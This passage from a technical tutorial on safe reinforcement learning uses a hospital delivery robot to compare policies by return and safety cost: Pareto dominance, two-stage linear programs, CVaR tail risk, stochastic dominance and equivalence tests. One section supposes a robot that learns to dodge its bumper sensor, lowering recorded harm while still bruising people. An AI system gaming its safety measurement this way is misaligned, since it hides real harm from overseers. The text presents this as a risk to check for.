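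A deterministic policy that may change route between runs gets round most of this, because the number of runs left is part of the state. Replacing B with E one run at a time gives

(10, 1), (10.4, 2), (10.8, 3), (11.2, 4), (11.6, 5), (12, 6)

The third of these uses E for two runs and B for three, and it beats A on both scores without a coin toss. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that such a path exists between any two neighbouring Pareto-optimal deterministic policies. Each step changes the action in one state, and every policy on the path is Pareto-optimal. But if the decision process has few states, the path may have only a few steps, with large gaps between them.

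### Finding the safest policy in two stages

If the hospital knows the transition probabilities, it can find the safest of the highest-return policies by solving two linear programs, which are problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the entries of ρ.

1. Maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a), subject to the flow equations and ρ ≥ 0. Call the result v.
2. Minimise Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a), subject to the same constraints and Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) = v.

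The action probabilities follow from ρ as before. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports no known linear program that uses those probabilities as the unknowns, though that might seem more natural. Such a program is difficult to write because the chance of reaching a later state is a product of earlier action probabilities, so the return is not linear in them.

For the first four routes, stage 1 gives v = 10 and might output A, B or any mixture of them. Stage 2 then selects B. For a constrained MDP, the hospital adds the budget constraint, Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, to stage 1. By the corollary, stage 2 can change the safety cost only when v is also the highest return possible without a budget.

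The same idea works in dynamic programming, which solves a decision process backwards from its end. It computes the best return from each state, keeps the actions that achieve it, and then minimises safety cost using only those actions. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does this for any number of ranked objectives. At each layer it also keeps actions within a tolerance ε of the best.

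Such a tolerance applies to every decision, so losses can add up. The fenced lane, D, earns 0.6 points less per run than the service corridor. With ε = 0.6, the program keeps the lane as an option at every run, and the second stage chooses it for all five because it has no bumps, so the robot loses 3 points per shift. In the linear program, the hospital can instead require the whole shift to earn at least v − 0.6. The safest policy then uses D on 20 percent of shifts and B on the rest, which gives (9.4, 0.8).

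A hospital that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn from experience. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that maximise a first reward, then maximise a second without reducing the first, and proves that they converge to policies that are optimal in that order. With return as the first reward and the negative of safety cost as the second, the algorithms carry out the two-stage method.

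### A penalty small enough to break only ties

The hospital can also combine the two stages by maximising J_r − λJ_c, with a positive λ small enough to put return first.

Such a λ exists in a finite problem, even with randomised policies, because a weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner of the polygon, and there are finitely many corners. Let g be the gap between the highest return of any deterministic policy and the next highest, and let h be the difference between the highest and lowest safety costs. Choosing a policy with less than the maximum return loses at least g points and saves at most λh. If

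λ < g / h

the loss is always larger, so the winner has the highest return. Among policies with that return, the one with the lowest safety cost wins.

If the courier keeps to one of the first four routes all shift, the best return is 10 and the next is 8, so g = 2. Safety costs run from 0 to 4, so h = 4, and any λ below g/h = 0.5 is safe. This bound is stricter than necessary, since B ranks first until λ reaches 3. The bound also depends on which policies are available. If the courier may change route between runs, a policy that passes the canteen once earns 9.6 points, so the gap is at most 0.4 and the bound at most 0.1.

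A large problem has too many deterministic policies to list, so g is hard to find. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) gives a bound that depends only on the coefficients of the linear program. After the coefficients are scaled to whole numbers, let Δ be the largest absolute value of the determinant of any square submatrix of the constraint matrix. Sum the absolute values of the reward coefficients, do the same for the cost coefficients, and let m be the larger sum. Then λ = 1/N breaks only ties if N is at least 3Δm.

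Their proof uses the fact that any solution that isn't the best can be improved by moving in some direction whose entries are whole numbers no larger than Δ. If this move changes the return, it does so by at least 1, because all the numbers are whole. The safety cost changes by at most Δm, which is at most N/3. After multiplying by λ = 1/N, the change in safety cost is at most 1/3, too little to outweigh the change in return.

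Unlike earlier bounds of this kind, this one doesn't depend on the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints. For a robot, those constants are the probabilities of starting in each state, so the same λ works wherever the robot starts. But N can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and λ may then be too small for a computer to handle accurately. The two-stage method avoids this difficulty because it never adds the two scores together.

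Language models have similar ties. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) considers a reward for accuracy alone, under which a model can reach the right answer in several equally good ways. A small penalty on length makes the shortest of them strictly best, and a small penalty on harm would break ties in the same way. In Lagrangian training, a designer could keep such a penalty by stopping λ at a small positive value instead of letting it fall to zero once a policy is within budget. In practice, noise in the estimates of J_r may hide the effect of so small a penalty.

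### Equally optimal policies that are 25 and 50 percent safe

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, study a problem in which policies with very different levels of safety can be equally optimal. A controller must stay safe throughout a run with at least a required probability, while using as little fuel or battery power as possible. They call this fuel or battery use "cost", but we call it "effort" here to distinguish it from safety cost.

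The usual approach minimises average effort over all runs, including failed ones. A robot that needs to succeed only 60 percent of the time can therefore improve its score by giving up on the other 40 percent to save its battery. This makes little sense when failure means a crash, because saving fuel doesn't matter if the aeroplane crashes.

Schmid and colleagues therefore give each run a weight between 0 and 1. The weight multiplies both the run's effort and its contribution to the safety requirement, so a run with zero weight counts towards neither. Failed runs get zero weight, and safe runs that take a lot of effort can get it too. If every safe run had to count in full, a robot could lower its total weighted effort by crashing when staying safe would take a lot of effort.

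Their example has a single decision. Doing nothing takes no effort and always ends in an unsafe state. Acting takes 1 unit of effort and ends safely half the time. The policy must have at least a 25 percent chance of ending safely.

Under the usual approach, the only optimal policy is to act with probability 0.5, which is safe 25 percent of the time. A robot that always acts does equally well under the new approach, because half its runs are safe and each of these gets a weight of ½.

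| Policy | Safe runs | Weight of a safe run | Weighted effort | Weighted safety | Ordinary average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| act half the time | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| always act | 50% | ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The two policies tie on weighted effort. If return is instead the negative of ordinary average effort, they are incomparable, because the safer one uses twice as much effort. The safer policy dominates only for someone who agrees that the effort of failed runs doesn't matter.

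Schmid and colleagues propose using the two-stage method to find the safest of the optimal policies. The second stage maximises safety while holding weighted effort at its best value. As printed, however, it measures safety with the same weights, and both policies in the example score 0.25 on that measure.

The corollary shows that this is a general problem. Weighted effort reaches its minimum, zero, when every run has zero weight. If the best value under the safety requirement is above zero, every optimal solution must meet the requirement exactly. All optimal solutions then have the same weighted safety, so the second stage has nothing to improve. The remedy is to maximise the ordinary probability of a safe run, which in the example selects the robot that always acts.

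They also tested the approach on a simulated robot that had 15 steps to reach a target without entering an unsafe area. Both methods aimed for a 60 percent chance of success in four environments, with effort averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Environment | All runs, usual method | All runs, new method | Successful runs, usual method | Successful runs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 | 12.53 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
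| Simple-Slit | 9.46 | 11.39 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 8.47 | 10.16 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 | 5.93 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

Failed runs took less than 1 unit of effort on average under the usual method, because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. Under the new method they took between 4 and 7, because the robot was trying to reach the target. If the success rates are equal, each method dominates the other on its own measure of effort, so dominance can't rank them until someone chooses a measure. These figures come from dynamic programming. When Schmid and colleagues trained the new method by reinforcement learning instead, its successful runs took more effort than the usual method's in three of the four environments.

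They found no measurable ambiguity of the 25-and-50-percent kind in tasks with more than a few steps. They attribute this to noise: even a bad position can lead to a low-effort, safe run, so every position offers its own trade-off between effort and safety. This suggests that exact ties are rare in noisy tasks unless, as in the courier's case, the reward ignores the difference between two options.

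### Discarding dominated continuations

The two-stage method finds only one policy. To see all the Pareto-optimal trade-offs, a hospital can use a form of dynamic programming that stores several score pairs for each state. Each pair belongs to a continuation, a plan for the rest of the shift. Whenever one continuation dominates another from the same state, the program deletes the dominated one.

This is safe because a local gain can never make the scores from the start worse. Suppose the robot reaches state s at step t with probability p. If it replaces one continuation from there with another, then

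change in J_r = γᵗ × p × (change in return from s)

change in J_c = γᵗ × p × (change in safety cost from s)

The factor γᵗp is never negative, and it is zero only if the robot never reaches s, as with the unused west wing. Suppose 30 percent of shifts end with an urgent sixth delivery. For that delivery, the lobby scores (2, 0.8) and the service corridor scores (2, 0.2), so the program deletes the lobby. Because the two routes tie on return, the return from the start stays the same, while the safety cost falls by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 bumps per shift.

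The deletion is justified only if the stored scores are correct, and they often aren't while a robot is still learning. *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons* (d'Almeida and Mossé, 2026) studies methods that keep a table of continuations and update it from experience. It calls a deletion based on misleading scores a spurious domination and identifies three causes.

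One problem is that the table compares continuations of different lengths. Suppose it has recorded three runs by the fenced lane, which total (4.2, 0), and only two by the service corridor, which total (4, 0.4). The lane seems to dominate, so the table drops the corridor. But over a full shift the lane scores (7, 0) and the corridor scores (10, 1), so neither dominates. A loop that earns reward can even dominate its own earlier steps, because each extra lap adds to the total. d'Almeida and Mossé add length as another score, with shorter being better. Three runs are longer than two, so the lane doesn't dominate and the corridor stays in the table. They can drop the extra score after training.

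Uneven experience is another cause, because estimates for actions that the robot takes often settle quickly, while estimates for rare ones are still far from their true values. d'Almeida and Mossé therefore keep a separate average of the immediate reward for each action, equal to the action's total reward so far divided by the number of tries. This removes the lag, but the average can still be wrong by chance after only a few tries. A robot has about a 13 percent chance of making two runs through the lobby without a bump. If it does, the lobby's average cost is zero, and A appears to dominate B.

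The last cause affects only robots whose work has no fixed end. A path that loops forever can collect unlimited reward, but until the program recognises the loop, the table records only the reward collected so far. A finite path may then seem better, and the program deletes the looping path. Detecting cycles explicitly before comparing them with other paths prevents this.

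## What expected cost leaves out

The two-stage method picks the policy with the lowest J_c among those with the highest return. That policy may not be the safest, because J_c is an average, and a policy that occasionally causes a disaster can still have a low average cost if most shifts are uneventful.

Suppose the hospital now sets the cost of each accident by its severity, instead of counting every accident as 1. A light bump has a cost of 1, a broken bone 100 and a permanent injury 900. Three policies each earn 10 points on every shift.

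| Policy | Harm | J_r | J_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | a light bump on every shift | 10 | 1 |
| L | a broken bone on 1 percent of shifts | 10 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| M | a permanent injury on 0.1 percent of shifts | 10 | 0.001 × 900 = 0.9 |

K and L have the same scores, so neither dominates the other. M has the same return and a lower safety cost, so it dominates both. Yet over 1,000 shifts, K causes 1,000 light bumps, while M has about a 63 percent chance of permanently injuring at least one person.

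This verdict could be right. If a permanent injury is 900 times as bad as a light bump, M does less harm in total than K, and a hospital that cares only about the total should choose it. But at a cost of 1,000 per permanent injury all three policies would tie, and at anything higher M would be the worst. Nobody can estimate the cost of an injury to within 10 percent. The hospital may also believe that no number of light bumps to different people is as bad as one permanent injury, in which case any fixed cost is wrong.

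### The worst episodes

A common alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. Let q(u) be the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define it as

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, from u = 1 − α to u = 1

Averaged over the worst 1 percent of shifts, the cost is 1 under K and 100 under L. Under M, a tenth of those shifts have a cost of 900 and the rest have none, so the average is 0.1 × 900 = 90. If this average replaces J_c, K dominates both L and M, even though M dominated K under J_c.

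| Measure | K | L | M | Safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected cost | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | M, then K and L tied |
| average of the worst 1 percent | 1 | 100 | 90 | K, M, L |
| average of the worst 0.1 percent | 1 | 100 | 900 | K, L, M |
| probability of any harm | 100% | 1% | 0.1% | M, L, K |
| probability of a cost above 25 | 0% | 1% | 0.1% | K, M, L |

The ranking depends on α as well as on the choice of measure. M beats L only if α is above 0.009, and it beats K only if the "worst" shifts make up more than 90 percent of all shifts.

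The probability of any harm has the opposite fault to the average, since it counts a light bump the same as a permanent injury. Counting only episodes whose cost exceeds a threshold helps, but costs of 26 and 900 still count the same if both exceed it. In *SCPO*, Mhamed and Gu (2023) train a network to predict the probability that an episode stays within its cost limit.

Anyone who calculates CVaR from counts of accidents needs the right formula. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, use one that is equivalent to the integral. In the same notation, it is the smallest value of

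η + E[max(0, C − η)] / α

over all numbers η, where C is the cost of an episode. For M at α = 0.01 the minimum is at η = 0, which gives 0.9 / 0.01 = 90 again. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, give a simpler definition, the average over episodes whose cost is at or above the cut-off for the worst share α. That works for continuous costs but fails when many episodes cost the same. M's cut-off for the worst 1 percent is zero, every shift costs at least zero, and the formula returns the ordinary average of 0.9.

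### Algorithms that change places

Tetteh and Fleming tested how much the choice matters for trained policies. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost budget of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten costliest. In PointGoal2, a simulated robot must reach goals among dense hazards. SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add an adjustable penalty to the standard algorithms SAC and PPO. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, penalises predicted tail cost. The last column follows from the two before it.

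| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Worst 10 percent | Other 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −0.2 | 55 | 475 | about 8 |
| OQ-SAC | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | about 25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.5 | 90 | 297 | about 67 |

SAC-Lagrangian has the lowest average cost and the highest tail cost, and PPO-Lagrangian has the reverse ranking. SAC-Lagrangian does almost none of the task and is nearly harmless in most episodes, but it does severe harm in a few. PPO-Lagrangian does moderate harm in most episodes.

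The change of measure also changes which algorithms dominate. With average cost, all three pairs are incomparable, because more return always comes with more cost. With tail cost, PPO-Lagrangian dominates OQ-SAC, which dominates SAC-Lagrangian. (Each row averages only three training runs, and the tail costs vary a lot between runs, so the gaps are less certain than they look. All three are far over budget on either measure.)

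On the easier PointGoal1, only CPO met the budget on average, with a cost of 19, so it would be the choice under a constrained MDP. But its worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 139, higher than the 110, 116 and 134 of three algorithms that exceeded the budget. CPO also had a return of 2.9, while those three each had more than 25.

Two of those three, SAC-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, had the same return to one decimal place, 25.4. SAC-Lagrangian had a lower average cost (48 against 52) and a lower tail cost (116 against 134), so it ranks above FOCOPS on either cost measure.

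Average cost and tail cost may well agree more often than they disagree. Hou and colleagues trained seven algorithms on five tasks, five times each. In 18 of the 175 runs, the finished policy met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. Most combinations of algorithm and task showed no such gap. On one task, Push1, ranking the seven algorithms by tail cost instead of average cost only swaps two pairs adjacent in the ranking. The test was artificial, though, because its cost was a small penalty for forceful actions plus a spike whenever the combined size of the robot's sensor readings passed a threshold. Each policy also had only 20 test episodes, so the "worst 5 percent" was a single episode.

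Training can lower a policy's average cost without lowering the cost of its worst episodes. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot et al., 2026) compares standard algorithms with versions that use a more pessimistic update. Both reduced average cost, but only the modified versions consistently shortened the high-cost tail. For one walking task, where a cost of one means a fall, the paper reports the 80th percentile of cost because the 95th stayed near one, so the worst episodes apparently still involved a fall.

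### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

A hospital with a scoring function f can apply it in two ways. It can score the average outcome, f(J_r, J_c), or it can score each shift and average the results, E[f(R, C)], where R and C are the return and cost of a single shift. Hayes and colleagues call the first method scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarised returns (ESR).

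The two are the same for a weighted sum because averaging is linear, so a weighted sum can't represent a dislike of rare disasters. M leads K and L by 0.1λ, and raising the penalty λ only extends that lead.

When a function f of return R and safety cost C is curved, its expected value can be far from its value at the expected return and expected cost. For example, suppose each shift is scored by f = R − C². One accident with a cost of 100 lowers the total score by 10,000, while 100 accidents on separate shifts with a cost of 1 each lower it by only 100, although both add the same amount to expected cost.

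| Policy | Score of the average, J_r − J_c² | Average of the scores, E[R − C²] |
|---|---|---|
| K | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| L | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90 |
| M | 10 − 0.81 = 9.19 | 10 − 0.001 × 810,000 = −800 |

M drops from first to last. When the hospital applies J_r − J_c² to averages, the function penalises only a high average, although it seems to penalise serious accidents heavily.

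Hayes and colleagues recommend scoring each outcome and then averaging the scores when a user benefits from single outcomes, as a patient does from a course of treatment. When the benefit comes from many runs together, they recommend averaging the outcomes first and scoring the result. Either method could suit a commuter, who might want to balance speed and comfort over a year of journeys or might want each journey to be tolerable.

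Because the courier works thousands of shifts, scoring the average is reasonable for deliveries, where a good day can make up for a slow one. It is much less reasonable for harm, because the patient with the broken bone gets no benefit from the 99 shifts on which nobody was hurt, however often the robot runs.

### Dominance between whole distributions

If the hospital wants to average scores but hasn't settled on a function, it can ask what every reasonable function would agree on. Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a definition. Policy π stochastically dominates π′ if their outcomes have different joint distributions and

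E[f(R, C)] under π ≥ E[f(R, C)] under π′

for every f that never falls when return rises or cost falls.

When every shift earns the same return, π dominates π′ if and only if π is no more likely than π′ to exceed each cost threshold and is less likely to exceed at least one.

| Chance of a cost | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 100% | 1% | 0.1% |
| above 50 | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| above 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

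K is the worst of the three at the first threshold, L at the second and M at the third, so none of them stochastically dominates another. But M ranks above both K and L on expected scores.

Stochastic dominance is at least as strict as Pareto dominance on J_r and J_c. If π stochastically dominates π′, then return alone and the negative of cost alone are two of the functions whose expected values must be at least as high under π, so π has at least as high a J_r and at most as high a J_c. π must also be strictly better on one of them, because the two policies' outcomes can be paired so that π's is never worse on return or cost. If both averages were equal, every pair would have to match exactly, so the distributions would be the same and neither policy would dominate.

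Stochastic dominance therefore never ranks a pair that ordinary dominance leaves unranked, and never reverses a ranking. It rules out fewer policies, and Cai and colleagues prove that it never rules out one that is Pareto-optimal by expected scores. Only one of K, L and M is Pareto-optimal by that measure, but all three remain when the hospital compares their distributions. The hospital can trust a ranking by stochastic dominance more, but will get one less often.

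### Harm in the runs that succeed

Two policies can have the same expected scores, and even the same distribution of cost, and still behave very differently.

| Policy | Half of the shifts | The other half | J_r | J_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 20 points, cost 0 | 0 points, cost 2 | 10 | 1 |
| W | 20 points, cost 2 | 0 points, cost 0 | 10 | 1 |

Under V, harm occurs only when the robot fails, so making the robot more reliable would reduce both failures and harm. Under W, every successful shift hurts somebody, so more success would mean more harm. CVaR doesn't capture this difference because it is calculated from costs alone.

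A score that combines return and cost within each episode can tell V and W apart. Mhamed and Gu count an episode's return only if its cost stays within the limit. With a limit of 1, V scores 10 and W scores zero. Mhamed and Gu warn that this rule can still favour a dangerous action. In one of their examples, an action that breaks the limit half the time has a reward so high that it outscores one that is always safe. They therefore multiply each reward by the probability of staying safe, raised to a power k. As k grows, only actions that are certain to be safe keep their reward.

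V and W also show that two definitions of dominance differ. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2022), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, compare cumulative probabilities. One policy dominates another if its chance of earning at most r while costing at least c is never higher, for any r and c, and is lower for some. They present this as equivalent to agreement among all increasing functions. The two are equivalent when only one score varies, but when both vary, the probability test is weaker. V has a 50 percent chance of earning nothing and costing 2, while W has none, and their cumulative probabilities are equal for every other combination of return and cost. W therefore dominates V by this test, even though the rule that counts only safe returns ranks V first.

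V and W are incomparable under Cai and colleagues' definition, which seems right. A hospital that mainly fears shifts where everything goes wrong would choose W, and one that won't accept injuries in exchange for deliveries would choose V.

The joint distribution may also explain when an algorithm can cut its tail cost. Tetteh and Fleming plotted 200 episodes for each of several OQ-SAC policies. In HalfCheetah, a running task, every episode was within budget and the median return was 2,931. In PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. In PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7 percent of episodes were safe. Across 38 training runs with tighter constraints on two navigation tasks, return fell towards zero and tail cost never came within budget. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that a policy can control its tail cost and keep its return only if it reliably produces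 episodes that are both safe and productive. They call this an association, since all the successes were in running tasks and all the failures in navigation.

### When the cost signal is wrong

All these measures are computed from the recorded cost, so none can correct errors in it. Suppose the hospital goes back to counting every accident as 1. The chance of any cost is still 100 percent under K, 1 percent under L and 0.1 percent under M. Stochastic dominance, the strictest of these relations, therefore ranks M first, L second and K last, even though M is the policy that permanently injures people.

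Many benchmarks assign the same cost to minor and severe violations. In Tetteh and Fleming's running tasks, each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost, however fast the robot is going. A policy that spends ten steps at double the limit has a lower cost than one that spends twenty steps just above it, so it dominates if their returns are equal.

Eckel and colleagues try to capture some of a violation's severity by measuring how long it lasts. They show two paths into a forbidden zone that have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps is eight on one and three on the other. Their measure divides the longest stretch in each training episode by the length of the episode, takes the largest value in each batch, and averages over batches. Duration is a good guide to harm when a robot pins somebody against a wall, but it may not be for the courier, because eight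 brief bumps could hurt eight people.

Unrecorded harm can also create a false ranking. Suppose the robot's sensors record every bump in the lobby but only a quarter of those in the service corridor. B's recorded average of one bump then corresponds to a true average of four, and B is no safer than A. If the sensors recorded an even smaller share, A would be safer, although B would still dominate it on the recorded scores. Better sensors in the corridor would raise B's recorded cost without changing the robot's behavior.

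Training makes this problem worse because it favours any behaviour that lowers the recorded cost. A robot with a contact sensor only on its front bumper might learn to squeeze past people sideways, which would lower the recorded cost without reducing the number of bruises. When policies tie on return, nothing counts against such a policy. If twenty policies earn the same return and each causes four bumps per shift, choosing the lowest recorded cost selects the policy whose bumps the sensors miss most often. The hospital can guard against this by checking the chosen policy against a record not used in training, such as injury reports from staff.

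### The tie argument with a better measure

The argument for choosing the safer of two policies with equal return still holds if J_c is replaced by any other measure for which higher is worse, whether or not it is an average. However, a different policy may then count as safer.

Suppose the service corridor is empty on nine shifts out of ten, but on the tenth a linen delivery fills it and the robot, under B, bumps into ten people. B's expected cost is still 1, but its worst 10 percent of shifts average ten bumps, compared with about 6.7 for A if A's bumps are independent. If this average (CVaR) replaces J_c, A dominates B.

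If the bumps are independent under both policies, B scores better than A on all of these measures. Suppose we draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the ten risky stretches in a shift, and the robot bumps into somebody under B if the number is below 0.1 and under A if it is below 0.4. Each policy then has the right chance of a bump on each stretch, and every bump under B is matched by one under A. B therefore stochastically dominates A. It has a lower expected cost, a lower average over its worst 10 percent of shifts (about 2.8 bumps), and a lower chance of exceeding any number of bumps from zero to nine.

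More generally, if two policies tie on return and one has a lower distribution of cost in this sense, that policy wins under every measure that never falls when costs rise. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) lists this property, monotonicity, among the axioms for coherent risk measures, a widely used family that includes CVaR.

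Tail cost makes it harder to find the safest tied policy. A linear program can minimise J_c because J_c is a sum over visits to states, but tail cost is not such a sum. The robot may also need to know how much cost it has accumulated. Mhamed and Gu describe a ten-step episode with a cost limit of 5, in which the best plan is to spend five steps in a costly state and then leave. A robot that sees only its present state can't tell when to leave. Adding the running total to the state solves this, but it increases the number of states from two to 20.

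The result about ties below the highest return still holds for tail cost if costs have an upper limit. Using a higher-return policy on a small share ε of shifts raises the average cost of the worst share α of shifts by at most ε/α times the largest possible cost. If ε is small enough, the mixture still has a lower tail cost than the dominated policy, and it has a higher return.

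## Judging a tie from measured results

A hospital has to estimate J_r and J_c from recorded shifts, and two estimated returns are almost never exactly equal, even if the true returns are. Suppose battery use varies from day to day, so that the return of a shift still averages 10 points under both A and B but has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 1. The hospital records 100 shifts under each policy and gets averages of 10.06 for A and 9.97 for B. On these figures, the two policies are incomparable. If the averages were swapped, B would strictly dominate A.

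Recording more shifts brings both averages closer to 10, but A's average still comes out higher half the time, whether the hospital records 100 shifts or a million. The difference in safety cost is much easier to establish. If bumps are independent, the hospital can estimate the three-bump gap from 100 shifts under each policy with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.18. It can therefore soon tell that B is safer, but no number of shifts will show that the returns are exactly equal, so it needs a rule for near-ties to apply dominance to measurements.

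### Ten runs on a circling task

The experiments of Spoor and colleagues show how much that rule matters. They trained policies with a range of fixed penalties and with two methods that adjust the Lagrange multiplier λ automatically. One was gradient ascent, the usual Lagrangian update. The other was a PID controller, which in their settings also reacted to the current excess cost. They trained each version with ten random seeds and averaged return and cost over the last 5 percent of training. These are four of the results for the task where a robot drives in circles, with the standard deviation between runs after each average.

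| Safety budget | Multiplier | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | fixed | 45.16 ± 1.06 | 4.75 ± 3.93 |
| 25 | PID | 46.10 ± 0.96 | 23.37 ± 6.63 |
| 10 | fixed | 43.42 ± 3.35 | 3.91 ± 2.60 |
| 10 | gradient ascent | 42.43 ± 5.25 | 9.61 ± 2.43 |

With a budget of 25, the averages are incomparable, and a constrained MDP prefers PID because both versions are within budget and PID has the higher return. The standard error of a gap between two averages of ten runs is

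√(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. For return this comes to 0.45, so the gap of 0.94 is about 2.1 standard errors. For cost it comes to 2.44, and the gap of 18.62 is about 7.6 standard errors.

The cost gap is therefore almost certainly real, while the return gap just misses the usual 5 percent significance level. The constrained rule picks PID for a 2 percent gain in return that may be partly due to chance, although PID's cost is nearly five times as high. Anyone willing to give up more than about 0.05 points of return to avoid one unit of cost would pick the fixed multiplier.

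With a budget of 10, the fixed multiplier strictly dominates gradient ascent on the averages. But the return gap of 0.99 is about 0.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 60 percent of the time. The cost gap of 5.70 is about 5 standard errors. These runs show that the fixed multiplier was safer, but not which version had the higher return.

Spoor and colleagues selected the fixed multiplier for each budget from a sweep of 25 values, which took 250 training runs per task. Selecting from many noisy results tends to favour lucky ones. Their total of 2,480 runs implies that they trained the selected multiplier again, which removes most of that luck if the new runs used new seeds. The selection was also not very precise. The multiplier chosen for a budget of 25 gave a cost of 4.75 here but 28.05 on a task where the robot pushes a box, so a designer who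 copied the procedure could not count on such a low cost.

These standard errors also measure how precisely ten runs estimate the average performance of the policies a training method produces, not the performance of a single policy. Spoor and colleagues warn that a method with good averages can still produce individual runs that exceed the budget. If costs under PID follow a bell curve, about 40 percent of its runs would exceed 25. A hospital installs one trained policy, so it needs to test that policy over many shifts and can't rely on the spread between other policies from the same method.

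### Showing that a difference is small

The return gap at a budget of 25 is not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish a tie or show that the fixed multiplier dominates. The test may have had too little data to detect a difference. Suppose A's true return were one point higher than B's, with the same standard deviation of 1 per shift. A comparison of four shifts under each policy would miss the difference about 70 percent of the time. If "no significant difference" counted as a tie, the hospital could make almost any two policies tie by measuring them badly.

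An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims a tie.

1. Before looking at the results, choose a tolerance ε_r, the largest difference in return that would not matter.
2. Compute a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference, which is a range calculated so that it contains the true difference 90 percent of the time.
3. Declare a tie only if the whole interval lies between −ε_r and ε_r.

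If the true difference is at least ε_r, this procedure wrongly declares a tie at most 5 percent of the time, because that error happens only when the interval misses the true difference on one particular side.

With a budget of 25, the interval for PID's lead in return over the fixed multiplier runs from about 0.2 to 1.7 points. The two therefore tie at a tolerance of 2 points, about 4 percent of the return, but not at a tolerance of 1. The interval excludes zero, so there may well be a real difference that is too small to matter at a tolerance of 2. With a budget of 10, the interval for the fixed multiplier's lead over gradient ascent runs from about −2.5 to 4.4 points, so the two do not tie at a tolerance of 2, even though the measured gap is close to 1.

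Dominance requires only half of this test, because the safer policy may gain any amount of return but must not lose more than ε_r. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. At a tolerance of 2, the fixed multiplier passes against PID, because it loses at most about 1.7 points. It fails against gradient ascent, because it could lose as much as 2.5. The evidence for dominance is therefore stronger against PID, where the averages are incomparable, than against gradient ascent, where one average strictly dominates the other.

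Spoor and colleagues set no tolerance, and 2 points is only an illustration. Someone who chooses the tolerance after seeing the interval can conclude either that the policies tie or that they don't, so the hospital should base the tolerance on what a point of return is worth.

Declaring a tie at a smaller tolerance requires more data. If A and B have equal true returns, the courier's hospital needs about 87 shifts under each policy to have a 90 percent chance of declaring a tie at a tolerance of 0.5 points. Halving the tolerance to 0.25 raises this to about 350. Testing both policies in a simulator on the same shifts, with the same crowds and battery, can require far fewer shifts. If the two returns have a correlation of 0.8 from shift to shift, most of the noise cancels in the difference, and fewer than 20 paired shifts are enough for a tolerance of 0.5.

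### Dominance with tolerances

The hospital can build tolerances for both scores into the definition of dominance. Let ε_r and ε_c be positive. Policy π dominates π′ with tolerances if

J_r(π) ≥ J_r(π′) − ε_r and J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π′) + ε_c

and at least one of these also holds:

J_r(π) > J_r(π′) + ε_r or J_c(π) < J_c(π′) − ε_c

Under this relation, π dominates π′ if it is worse by at most the tolerance on each score and better by more than the tolerance on at least one. With ε_r = 0.1, B dominates A even after the new lobby floor raises A's return to 10.01. The relation never reverses a ranking by exact dominance, because π must be better than π′ on at least one score, which means π′ can't exactly dominate π.

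Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use one tolerance, ε, and call a policy approximately Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves every score by at least ε and some score by more. At ε = 0 this is ordinary Pareto optimality, which A fails because of B. At any positive ε, B no longer rules A out, because B doesn't improve the return. If the courier must keep to one of its first four routes, A is approximately Pareto-optimal however many bumps it causes. The definition suits their purpose of measuring how far an imitation of expert behaviour falls short, but with a positive ε it can't be used to show that one of two policies tied on return is safer.

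### Small concessions that add up

Unlike exact dominance, dominance with tolerances is not transitive. Suppose both tolerances are 0.5 and the hospital considers these policies in turn:

(10, 4), (9.6, 3), (9.2, 2), (8.8, 1), (8.4, 0)

Each policy dominates the one before it, because it has one fewer bump and returns only 0.4 points less. But the third policy returns 0.8 points less than the first, which is more than the tolerance, so those two are incomparable. The last policy returns 1.6 points less than the first, even though each step between them was within the tolerance.

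It can't go round in a circle, however. To prove this, divide each score by its tolerance and take the difference:

S(π) = J_r(π)/ε_r − J_c(π)/ε_c

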